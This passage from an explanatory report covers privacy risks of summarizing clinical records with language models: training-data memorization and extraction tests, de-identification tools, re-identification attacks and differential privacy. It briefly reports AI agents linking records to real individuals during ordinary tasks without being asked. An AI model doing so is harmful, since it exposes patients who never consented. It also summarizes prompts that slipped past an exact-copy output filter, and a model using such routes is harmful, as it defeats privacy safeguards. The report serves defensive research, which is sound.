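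The maximum exposure here is 13.29, for a code ranked first. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) explains that if the model has memorized nothing, the rank will be around 5,000 and the exposure about 1. Because the hospital drew the code at random, a model that had not memorized it would rank it 40th or better only 0.4% of the time, even if the model generally assigns higher probability to codes like 1234. The model may not write even a code ranked first, since all 10,000 may be improbable, so testers should also check what it generates.

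Whether a model memorizes a planted secret depends heavily on how the developer plants it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails, a task close to summarizing. Every target text contained a code. When the original email also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it once the researchers removed it from the input, even after many repetitions in training. When the researchers blacked out the code in the original email, the models had to memorize it to reproduce it, and they often did.

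If hospitals clean their training data by removing names from the notes but leave them in the doctors' summaries, they recreate the condition that caused the most memorization. The same could happen when a doctor adds a detail to a summary from memory that isn't in the note.

A canary's measured exposure also depends on the other canaries in the training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the model on a mix of codes that appeared up to 64 times, those that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure. Their exposure fell to the level expected without memorization when every code appeared only twice. A hospital could therefore plant a few canaries, find no sign of memorization, and still have a model that has memorized real patients' records.

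### What makes a model memorize more

Repetition usually increases memorization, and medical records contain a lot of it. Doctors often copy text from a patient's previous note into the next one, so a sentence about an old diagnosis may appear in the training data ten times. Removing duplicate notes would leave these copies in place, because the rest of each note differs. But in the German records, Szep and colleagues found that a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger.

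A language model can memorize a secret that appears only once in its training data. Carlini and colleagues added a single sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news, then trained a model much smaller than the collection. The model completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first few digits.

Larger models tend to memorize more. Li and colleagues tested two versions of Meditron, a medical model trained on clinical guidelines, by giving them the first 50 tokens of guideline texts. The 7-billion-parameter version reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 10% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 22%. Memorization is useful for guidelines, since a doctor wants the correct dose, but harmful when the text is a patient's history.

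Models also reproduce more training text when the prompt matches a longer stretch of it. The next table shows the share of hospital records from which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens, before and after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on those records.

| Tokens of the record in the prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0% | 2.3% |
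| 100 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 300 | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 500 | 7.2% | 28.2% |

Medical notes contain so much standard wording that a model can sometimes continue one correctly without having seen it, which is how the original model reached 7.2% without training on these records. The difference between the columns is therefore a better estimate of what fine-tuning added, and it reaches 21 percentage points. The bottom rows of the table apply to a summarizer whenever it works on a note much like one from its training, because its prompt contains the whole note.

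### Why a filter for exact copies is not enough

A hospital could try to block memorized text by rejecting any summary that exactly matches text in the training records. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every exact match, but the model still leaked training data. Prompts that asked for a slightly different style bypassed the filter, and sometimes the original prompts did too. The filter stops the model from writing the next word of an exact copy, but the model can then produce a different word and continue with the same content.

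Summarizers are designed to reword, so memorized text in their output is particularly likely to get past a filter that looks for exact matches. In tests by Li and colleagues on medical texts, measures that allow for changed wording flagged up to twice as many possible instances of memorization as exact matching did. Some of those would be ordinary medical phrasing, though, so a filter based on similarity would also reject good summaries.

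### Tests on models trained with clinical records

Lehman and colleagues ran the first well-known test on hospital notes in 2021. They trained BERT, a small early language model, on intensive-care notes and then tried to recover patients' names and conditions from it. Their simple methods recovered nothing meaningful. But this is weak evidence about current summarizers, because BERT fills gaps in a text and doesn't write long passages.

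*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, for three epochs on 378,035 notes that still contained patients' identities. The notes came from 26,948 patients of small family practices in the United States. The researchers then asked the model to write notes about specific patients, first giving it facts that an acquaintance might know and then adding more private ones.

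When the prompt contained only public facts such as age, occupation and marital status, 4.8% of the average output matched the patient's real notes. When it contained the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice, 95.9% of outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's notes, and these outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes. An appointment reminder contains most of this information, as does the top of any new note that a clerk might ask the model to summarize. A summary of a visit about a sore knee could therefore include details from a visit years earlier.

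The researchers also checked whether the outputs revealed sensitive diagnoses. To rule out guessing, they compared patients from the training data with similar patients whose notes the model had never seen. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. With the visit details, the AUROC for HIV was 0.82 for patients in the training data and about 0.50 for the others, and for abortion it was 0.91 and about 0.62. With public facts alone, being in the training data made no difference on average.

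These scores cover only outputs that mentioned the condition. For HIV, about a third of outputs across all the prompts did. Some of the copying was harmless. When the prompt contained the visit details, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient does not have. Still, the comparison with unseen patients is strong evidence that this model had memorized diagnoses.

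Li and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. Its outputs for those records contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information that also appeared in the patients' notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the ages may be guesses, since there is no matching count for a model without this fine-tuning, and some of the names may belong to doctors. The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped with the records and found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed. Those outputs contained 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use, that are not standard identifiers.

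In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) used medical and legal conversations with invented personal details. They found that even a small private dataset can leak, and that knowing a little about a person substantially increases the chance of recovering more.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports less alarming results for a model trained on de-identified sequences of medical codes instead of text. Age and similar basic facts were not enough to draw out sensitive diagnoses, and the researchers could not reliably tell whose records had been used in training. The model predicted more when given more of a patient's history, but much of this was ordinary medical inference. In one case it predicted HIV from a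 very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, which is harder to explain, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else in the record.

The type of training probably accounts for some of these differences. Ronaghi and colleagues trained their model to predict the notes, including every name and diagnosis. Memorizing the notes is less useful to a summarizer trained only to predict summaries. The evidence from German hospital records, where names appeared only in the input, is mixed. When Szep and colleagues supplied the first letter of each name, fine-tuning a small Llama model raised the number of correct completions from 25 to 91, but these covered only 15 different names both before and after fine-tuning.

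None of these figures measures how often one patient's details appear in another patient's summary. The researchers mostly prompted the models with facts or text from the same patient's record, which makes a match more likely. The risk is presumably lower for the teacher and the engineer, and presumably highest when two patients share something rare.

### The record that nobody could trace

In the study by Hughes and colleagues, the fine-tuned Llama 70B produced a fragment of a patient record that had no source in its input, which may be an example of this kind of leak. The fragment contained a man's name, a unit number, admission and discharge times, a date of birth and the name of the orthopaedics department. The researchers did not find the record in their fine-tuning data either, and suggested that the model had invented it or reproduced it from its original training data.

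The fragment looks real because it has the layout of a hospital record, but a model can learn that layout from thousands of notes and fill it with made-up values. The man was born on 28 May 2096 and admitted on 28 May 2140, his birthday. The matching dates suggest that the record is invented, since the model may have repeated a date, but they don't prove it, because about one patient in 365 is admitted on a birthday. The year 2140 isn't evidence either way, because the dataset behind these notes replaces real dates with future ones.

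The output alone can't show whether a record was memorized or invented, since both can consist of exactly the same words. Failing to find the record in the fine-tuning data doesn't completely rule out memorization, because a model can combine pieces of several records. In the study by Ronaghi and colleagues, 29% of the continuous copied passages joined text from more than one note. Researchers could compare the probability of this name with that of other names in the same position, as in a canary test, and repeat the comparison on the model before fine-tuning. A much higher probability for this name would suggest memorization, but confirming it would require the original training data, which Llama's developer, Meta, has not published.

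A hospital that trains a model on its own records can at least search them when a summary includes a name that isn't in the records being summarized. It should treat the name as a possible disclosure until it has searched.

### Prompting a general model or fine-tuning on records

An organization that only prompts a general model avoids this risk for its own records, as long as the provider doesn't train on the prompts. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* warns that a shared assistant with weak separation between sessions may still expose text from an earlier patient. Engineers can fix that fault and delete the stored text, which is much easier than removing one patient's data from a trained model's parameters.

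Fine-tuning raised the share of correct first diagnoses in the Yale study from 48.6% to 54.8%, and it sharply reduced leaks from the prompt in some of the tests by Hughes and colleagues. Prompting is still the better default for summaries, and fine-tuning makes sense only if a test on the organization's own documents shows that prompting isn't good enough.

An organization that fine-tunes a model can follow Hughes and colleagues, who trained on documents with invented identities and summaries without identifiers. Any name the model memorized would then be fictitious, although a rare medical history could still identify a real patient. The organization should also remove text copied between notes and check that the summaries contain only information found in the notes. Differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the model, offers more formal protection.

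Additional training against leaks can help, but not reliably. When Szep and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama to prefer text with names masked, the number of names they could extract from it with a first-letter hint fell from 48 to 3. But on the smallest model, the best methods reduced direct memorization by only about 40%.

Before release, the organization should repeat the same tests with the original model and with records kept out of training, because a count of leaked values means little without those comparisons. It should also limit who can use the model, since anyone who can enter prompts may be able to extract text from the training records. For example, a model trained on the whole hospital's notes should not be open to staff who are allowed to see only one department's notes.

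## Removing identifiers before or after the summary

A hospital can remove identifiers from a note before the model reads it, or from the summary after the model writes it. Neither order was safer for every model that Hughes and colleagues tested. The same operations work in both cases, and the table shows five of them applied to one sentence of the engineer's note, with an invented name and town: "Robin Keller, a 43-year-old retired engineer from Marden, entered hospital on 17 August 2026 and went home on 12 September 2026."

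| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | NAME, a 43-year-old retired engineer from PLACE, entered hospital on DATE and went home on DATE. |
| Consistent codes | PERSON-7, a 43-year-old retired engineer from PLACE-3, entered hospital on DATE-1 and went home on DATE-2. |
| Realistic substitutes | Alex Brandt, a 43-year-old retired engineer from Linton, entered hospital on 17 August 2026 and went home on 12 September 2026. |
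| Coarsening | A retired professional aged 40 to 49 from the north of the county entered hospital in summer 2026 and stayed about four weeks. |
| Date shifting | Robin Keller, a 43-year-old retired engineer from Marden, entered hospital on 13 July 2025 and went home on 8 August 2025. |

Most systems combine several of these methods. Deletion removes the most information, but it makes people indistinguishable. If a note names a patient's sister and surgeon, both names become NAME, and the model may confuse the two people in the summary.

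Codes such as PERSON-7 distinguish people because each person keeps the same code throughout. This is pseudonymization, because anyone who holds the key can turn the codes back into names. A hospital can use the key to restore the names once the model has answered. If the hospital uses the same codes in every note, a researcher can follow a patient over several years. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes software for de-identifying clinical notes, points out that drawing a new random substitute at each occurrence destroys this link between a patient's notes. But the link also helps an intruder, who can identify all of a patient's notes after recognising the patient in one of them.

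Realistic substitutes help when the software misses an identifier. If it replaces 19 of 20 names, the reader sees 20 ordinary names and can't tell which one is real. But the text now contains false statements that look true, so readers need a warning.

Date shifting moves every date in a patient's record by the same secret number of days, 400 in the table, so the stay is still 26 days long. Weekday patterns can narrow down this offset. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), 91.4% of 4,770 hospital notes were dated Monday to Friday. Someone with many shifted dates for one patient can rule out every offset that puts routine notes on weekends, which leaves roughly one offset in seven. The paper recommends a separate offset for each patient or stay, longer than a year where possible, and still classes the result as pseudonymized.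 A single missed date can also reveal the offset. If the note still contains "scan on 18 August 2026, the day after admission", the reader can work out the real admission date, compare it with the shifted one, and recover all the other dates.

### How software finds identifiers

The oldest tools for finding identifiers use rules and lists. A rule can recognise a phone number by its format, and a list can catch common surnames, but a list that includes "Parkinson" may also remove a diagnosis. A named-entity recogniser is a smaller model that developers train on notes with the identifiers marked, so that it learns to recognise them from context. A large language model needs only an instruction to list the identifiers.

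Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined these methods in a toolkit that runs inside the hospital. The language model reads the note in pieces of 2,000 characters and returns a list of identifiers. Ordinary software then searches the note for each item, ignores any that don't appear in it, and replaces everything that at least one detector flagged. If a detector fails, the toolkit returns nothing, so nobody mistakes a partly cleaned note for a clean one.

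Researchers score such tools with two fractions:

- Recall = identifiers the software found ÷ all identifiers in the text
- Precision = flagged passages that really are identifiers ÷ all flagged passages

Suppose a note contains 20 identifiers and the software flags 24 passages, 19 of them correctly. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 79%. The missed identifier may expose the patient, and deleting the five wrongly flagged passages may remove medical information.

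### Why 99% recall can leave identifiers in 18% of notes

Recall is measured per identifier, but a hospital releases whole notes. If a tool has 99% recall, each note contains 20 identifiers, and the misses are independent, the chance that the tool catches every identifier in a note is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The other 18% of notes, about seven of the department's 40, keep at least one identifier. With 61 identifiers per note, the average in the hospital records that Hughes and colleagues used, 46% of notes would keep at least one. To reduce that share to 1% with 20 identifiers per note, the tool would need 99.95% recall.

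Misses are rarely independent, because a tool that misses a nickname once will probably miss it every time. In 100 notes with 20 identifiers each, 99% recall means 20 misses. These could all be in one note or spread over 20, so the share of affected notes is between 1% and 20%, and the estimate of 18% is near the top of that range. Finding the actual share requires a count of the notes with at least one miss, which Burkin did not report.

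Recall also weights all identifiers equally. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, point out that a tool can score well by removing genders and large states while missing birth dates and small towns. Many tests also count an identifier as found if the software removed any part of it. In Burkin's tests on discharge summaries, the rule-based tool Philter removed at least part of 99% of identifiers but removed only 83% of their characters.

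### What current tools find

The next table gives recall and precision, in percent, for two versions of Burkin's toolkit and four existing tools with their default or published settings. The language model is Gemma 4, which runs on a single graphics card.

| Tool | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
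| Language model, rules and recogniser | 99 | 54 | 95 | 96 |
| Language model and rules | 97 | 83 | 94 | 99 |
| Stanford/Penn (trained recogniser) | 96 | 64 | 74 | 98 |
| deid (rules and lists) | 97 | 73 | 92 | 96 |
| Philter (rules and lists) | 91 | 7 | 99 | 72 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 33 | 59 | 29 | 96 |

The older tools are still competitive. deid did about as well as the language model on the nursing notes, although its developers had built it on those notes. The low recall of Stanford/Penn on the discharge summaries partly reflects the test. Burkin had filled gaps left by an earlier de-identification with invented details, and nearly all the misses were names in gaps whose original content was unclear. At 95% recall, the best version of the toolkit still missed 1,371 identifiers in 494 summaries, or almost three per summary.

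Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. When Burkin had the language model review the identifiers it had listed, the model rejected about a quarter of the real ones.

Commercial language models have similar recall. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, using a prompt that listed HIPAA's 18 kinds of identifier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance, with 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. The two dedicated tools found 76% and 80% of identifiers, though one of them normally also uses a list of each patient's known details, which the researchers withheld to keep the comparison fair. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (2025) reports a UK test on 3,650 records in which a dedicated Microsoft service performed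 best and approached the performance of clinicians. Smaller language models often deleted too much or invented text.

Many of the misses in Texas were local terms, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. When Palacios and colleagues named these kinds of terms in the prompt, Sonnet found 48 of the 61 it had missed. The human annotators had missed some identifiers too. After an expert corrected the annotations of the ten notes with the most disagreement, Sonnet's recall with the original prompt fell from 97% to 85% on those notes, although its output was no worse than before. A hospital should test a tool on its own notes and, before trusting the score, have someone check whether the tool's apparent false alarms are identifiers the annotators missed.

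### k-anonymity and the only patient with the disease

Even perfect detection would protect the engineer only if removing direct identifiers made the text impossible to trace to a person. The usual test for this is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least k records, so someone who knows all of a person's quasi-identifiers still can't narrow the search to fewer than k records. Krčo and colleagues report that the UK standard for health data uses k = 5.

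Suppose the department turns its 40 notes into a table of ages and places. Only the engineer is 43 and from Marden, so k is 1. After coarsening, the engineer is one of six patients aged 40 to 49 from the north of the county. But if the department adds the disease, k is 1 again however broad the age range, because no other patient has it. To raise k to five, the department would have to replace the disease with something like "a long-term illness", which would make the summary useless to the researcher who studies this disease.

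Free text makes the same problem worse, because a note can mention anything, while a table has a few fixed columns. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, a detail that no standard list of identifiers includes. Ten yes-or-no facts can form 1,024 combinations, so a handful of such details will usually make each of 40 patients unique.

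*Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision* (2022) mentions two adaptations of k-anonymity to text, k-safety and k-confusability. Any such measure depends on an assumption about which facts an outsider could know. Someone can decide this for a table by going through its columns, but as Ford and colleagues note, nobody knows which facts a text document contains until a person or a program has read it.

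### From clues to names

To identify someone from a unique record, an intruder still has to notice the clues and connect them to a person, which used to take a skilled investigator hours. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that language models could find such clues. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' own labels about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labour. One user had mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Anonymization tools did not stop the models from inferring ages and locations, since a tool that looks for names does not remove a reference to a traffic rule.

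Krčo and colleagues tested how well 12 anonymization tools prevent re-identification. They used US census data to choose people whose combinations of attributes made them easy to identify, and had a language model write texts about them. Each tool cleaned the texts, and another model then tried to recover the attributes. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or enough other attributes to leave fewer than five matching people in the country. On average, 44% of people were re-identified when the texts gave their details in standard form, and 69% when the wording was unusual.

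The best evidence on real clinical notes comes from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*. They used Philter to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, then trained BERT to predict the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and neighbourhood income, and the note's year and month, from the remaining text. They then selected the patients in a database who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At best, they had a 0.34% chance of finding the right patient, compared with 0.0091% from always guessing the most common values.

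That is 37 times the baseline but still only about one patient in 300. The six facts are also crude. They form 5,760 combinations, so about 30 of the hospital's 170,283 patients would share each one if patients were spread evenly. The attack made no direct use of rare diseases or unusual jobs, the kind of detail that would identify the engineer, and BERT is far weaker than current models. The model could predict a patient's borough from the diagnosis alone with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC rose to 0.78 with the whole scrubbed note, close to the 0.83 for the original note.

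Models that can search the web are much better at identifying people who have left traces there. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the names and links. An AI agent then identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. In a larger test, the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 forum accounts. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, their method found 45.1% of the matches, while an older method without language models found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts are easier to find than most.

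In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) also tested the defences. They had a model write 822 interviews about work, based on public information about real people, and removed the direct identifiers. The five best attackers identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three models still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li then tried several kinds of anonymization on 143 interviews that at least one attacker had already solved:

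| Change to the interview | Average success of 12 attackers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Named entities masked with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Named entities masked, then text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Passages deleted that a model had learned to recognise as risky | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking helped little because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a time period. At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the masked interviews. Realistic false details worked better, but some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

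Identification can also happen by accident. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during ordinary tasks, without being asked. A researcher who asks an agent for background on a rare case might therefore get the patient's name.

### What the reader would have to know already

Many of these attacks rely on information that an ordinary recipient lacks. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the complete patient database. The web searches worked on people who had described their lives in public, which a hospital patient may not have done.

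Ford and colleagues make the most detailed case that the risk is low. They consider notes with realistic substitutes in a secure data environment, where approved researchers can analyse the text but cannot take it away or bring in other data. They multiply three probabilities:

Risk = P(the software misses an identifier) × P(an attacker recognises it as real) × P(an attacker gets access)

They estimate the first at 0.01 to 0.03, based on the recall of the best tools, and the other two at close to zero. They know of no case in the UK in which a patient was re-identified because health data was shared. A review of earlier attacks found only one on health data that met an existing de-identification standard, and it identified 13 people in 100,000.

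This argument is convincing for research inside such an environment, but the formula has gaps. It uses the miss rate per identifier, and the rate per note can be many times higher. It also covers only missed identifiers, although Ford and colleagues list unique events, like the broken lift, as a separate route to re-identification. The low result depends mostly on controlled access. If the hospital emails the engineer's summary to an outside researcher, access is no longer controlled, and the researcher can paste the text into a model with web search.

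The argument fails completely for readers who know the patient, such as the engineer's neighbours. A stranger with a well-cleaned summary probably could not identify a patient who has a common illness and no public profile, but the hospital should assume that some readers could identify the engineer.

### What removal costs the reader

Removing more text lowers the risk, but it also removes medical information. Suppose the engineer's note reads, "Antibiotic started 19 August, rash on 21 August, antibiotic stopped 22 August, rash gone by 25 August." These dates suggest that the drug caused the rash. Without them, a summarizer might report that the doctors gave the antibiotic to treat the rash. The next doctor could then prescribe the drug again.

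*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) draws on de-identified discharge summaries that no longer contain explicit dates and times, so its developers could reconstruct the order of events only from phrases such as "three years ago" and "since yesterday". Date shifting avoids most of this loss, although it can hide a link to the season or to an outbreak. Another option is to replace calendar dates with days since admission, as in "antibiotic on day 3, rash on day 5, antibiotic stopped on day 6". This keeps the medical meaning, but someone who visited the engineer that week could still recognise the sequence.

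False alarms, where a tool removes text that identifies nobody, also do damage. *TIDE 2.0* cites a review by physicians in which most false alarms changed the clinical meaning of the note, which the usual accuracy scores did not reflect. In Burkin's nursing notes, Philter deleted 7.8% of the text that identified nobody, compared with 0.6% for the toolkit version with the highest recall. Both shares are small, but the deleted words can include drug names.

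Summaries can remain useful for some purposes after identifiers are removed. *AspirinSum* (2024) reports that its de-identified summaries kept most of the original documents' usefulness for automatic classification, which requires much less detail than treatment does. A count of patients by type of work can use "retired professional", but the treating doctor may need to know that the patient was an engineer.

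## What differential privacy promises, and why it cannot cover a faithful summary of one record

Removing identifiers protects a patient only if the hospital guesses correctly what readers already know. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2006, doesn't depend on such a guess. It limits how much any one record can change what a procedure is likely to publish, so even a reader who knows every other record learns little about that one. A hospital can stay within this limit and still write a useful summary of a collection of records, but it provably can't do so for a summary of one record.

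### The definition

Let x be the department's 40 discharge notes and x′ the same notes without the engineer's. Two datasets that differ in one record, like these, are neighbours. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a summary, partly by chance. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set of outputs E:

Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E] + δ

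E could be, for example, all the summaries that mention the rare disease. The left side is then the probability that M writes one of them from all 40 notes, and the right side limits it based on the probability that M writes one from the other 39. Since e is about 2.718, if δ is zero and ε is 1, including the engineer's note can make such a summary at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. The inequality also has to hold with x and x′ swapped, so including the note can't make any summary much less likely either.

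The term δ allows for rare failures. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, note that developers often set δ below 1 divided by the number of records. A larger value can permit absurd procedures, such as picking one of the 40 notes at random and publishing it in full, which would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/40.

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a summary, so nobody can check for it by reading the summary. A model that always writes the same summary from the same notes usually isn't differentially private. If it mentions the disease when given all 40 notes but not when one note is removed, the probability of a mention falls from 1 to 0, and no value of ε makes 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 true.

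The usual remedy is to add random noise. In Wu's insurance example, counts of 417 and then 418 exposed one employee. If the insurer adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε, to a count, any reported number is almost as likely when the true count is 417 as when it is 418. The two probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

### Budgets that add up and rewriting that costs nothing

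Researchers call ε a privacy budget because every release from the same records uses some of it. If one summary satisfies the definition with ε₁ and another with ε₂, publishing both satisfies it with ε₁ + ε₂, a property called composition. When the procedures draw their noise independently, the probabilities multiply and so do the limits: e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Twelve monthly summaries at ε = 0.5 each therefore have a combined ε of 6 for a patient whose record is in all of them.

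More precise formulas give a lower total ε for many small releases than simple addition does, in exchange for a small δ. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods for a reader who starts out 50% sure that someone is in the data and sees a series of releases at ε = 0.05 each. The limit on how sure the reader can become passes 80% after 28 releases with simple addition, and after 96 with the best formula. With either method, protection weakens as releases accumulate. In another of the paper's examples, a company publishes statistics every day with a small budget, and the limit reaches 83% after a week and 96% after a month.

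When releases cover different people, the total privacy loss is the largest loss from any one release, rather than the sum. If each patient is on only one ward, for example, the hospital can summarize every ward separately, and the total is the loss from the least private summary.

The other useful property is post-processing, which means anyone can rewrite a differentially private output without weakening the privacy guarantee. The hospital could have an ordinary language model turn noisy counts into a readable paragraph, then have it translated and shortened, and ε would stay the same. This holds only if the rewriting doesn't use the records again. If a clerk pastes in a few original notes to make the paragraph livelier, the guarantee no longer covers the result.

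In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use both properties to prove that a system for summarizing chatbot conversations is differentially private. They add up the privacy budgets of the three steps that use the conversations. The final step, in which a language model writes the summaries from keywords, adds nothing to the total.

### From ε to a reader's belief

A value of ε is hard to judge until it is translated into what a reader could come to believe. Kazan and colleagues consider a reader who knows everyone else's records and the engineer's details, but not whether the engineer is in the data. The reader starts with a suspicion of probability q and updates it after seeing the summary. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio:

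Pr[this summary, if the engineer is in the data] ÷ Pr[this summary, if not]

With δ = 0, the ratio is at most e^ε, so:

Highest possible belief = q / (q + (1 − q)e^(−ε))

A suspicion of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, those odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of 2.7%.

| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
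| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20 | 16.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 60.0% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Ponomareva and colleagues describe values of ε below 1 as strong and values below 10 as reasonable. The second description seems generous given the table, since at ε = 10 the guarantee would allow a faint suspicion to become near certainty. But these are upper limits on what a reader could learn. Few readers know every other record, and Kazan and colleagues point out that some procedures can't reach the limits. A procedure with ε = 10 may therefore leak very little, but the hospital would have to test it to show that, because the definition alone doesn't guarantee it.

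When δ is above zero, a belief can occasionally go past the limit. For example, a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee complained in a survey. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0000001, the manager's estimate after seeing the results has at least a 99% chance of being between 48% and 52%.

### Facts about the whole group

Differential privacy doesn't prevent readers from learning about a person through general facts about people. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms Mary, but it would have harmed her even if she had not taken part in the study.

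The same applies if all 40 patients in the department tested positive for a resistant bacterium. A neighbour who knows that the engineer was a patient there can infer the engineer's probable result, even from a noisy count close to 40. The guarantee permits this inference because the other 39 results would have supported nearly the same conclusion, but the engineer may well consider it a breach.

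According to *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), differential privacy promises that readers will draw almost the same conclusions whether or not any one person's data is included, whatever they knew beforehand. The EDPB's with-and-without check for leaks relies on a similar comparison.

### A word, a record or a person

The definition protects one record, and the hospital has to decide what counts as a record. If it chooses a single note and the engineer has five notes in the data, the engineer's guarantee weakens from ε to 5ε. At ε = 1 per note, a 1% suspicion could rise to 60% instead of 2.7%.

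The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record, which usually requires more noise. Even then, its files may not match people exactly. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of someone with two accounts, whose ε rises from 1 to 2, which weakens the protection but doesn't remove it.

Organizations sometimes choose a smaller unit so they can report a smaller ε. *DPolicy* (2025) reports that organizations that publish regularly often protect only one month of each person's data at a time. *DPolicy* also cites research showing that wrong assumptions about the unit had created a false sense of privacy in a Google release of location data. Readers therefore can't interpret an ε unless the organization also states the unit.

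Free text makes it harder to choose the unit to protect. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce and Bob then tells Charlie. Protecting single words or sentences is not enough, because the divorce comes up in several messages. Protecting everything Alice wrote leaves out Bob's messages, and protecting all of Alice's conversations leaves out the one between Bob and Charlie. Ideally, the unit would be the secret itself, but then someone would have to find every passage that refers to it, which differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary.

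Differential privacy protects a fact less when more people's records contain it. If the fact appears in k people's records, the guarantee weakens to kε. Brown and colleagues object that a widely shared fact can be just as sensitive. Their example is the Panama Papers, which hundreds of journalists discussed in secret for about a year.

They are concerned with language models trained on all kinds of private text, and they accept that differential privacy works well when each person contributes one record about themselves. Discharge notes are closer to that case than text messages are, since the hospital files each note under one patient. But if the engineer's spouse is also a patient, the spouse's note may mention caring for a partner with the rare disease, and protecting all of the engineer's notes would not protect that mention.

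Court files are harder because a single custody case concerns two parents and a child. *It's My Data Too* (2025) studies training data in which each text belongs to several people, and notes that whoever manages the data must decide which people to link to each text.

### Why one record is too few

Now suppose that the dataset is the engineer's note alone and the summary has to give the diagnosis. The argument has four premises:

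1. The summary names exactly one diagnosis from a list of m.
2. Whichever diagnosis the record contains, the summary names it correctly with probability p.
3. Any record may be exchanged for any other, so records with different diagnoses are neighbours.
4. The procedure satisfies differential privacy with some ε, and δ = 0.

Call the engineer's diagnosis number 1. By premise 2, a summary of the engineer's note names diagnosis 1 with probability p.

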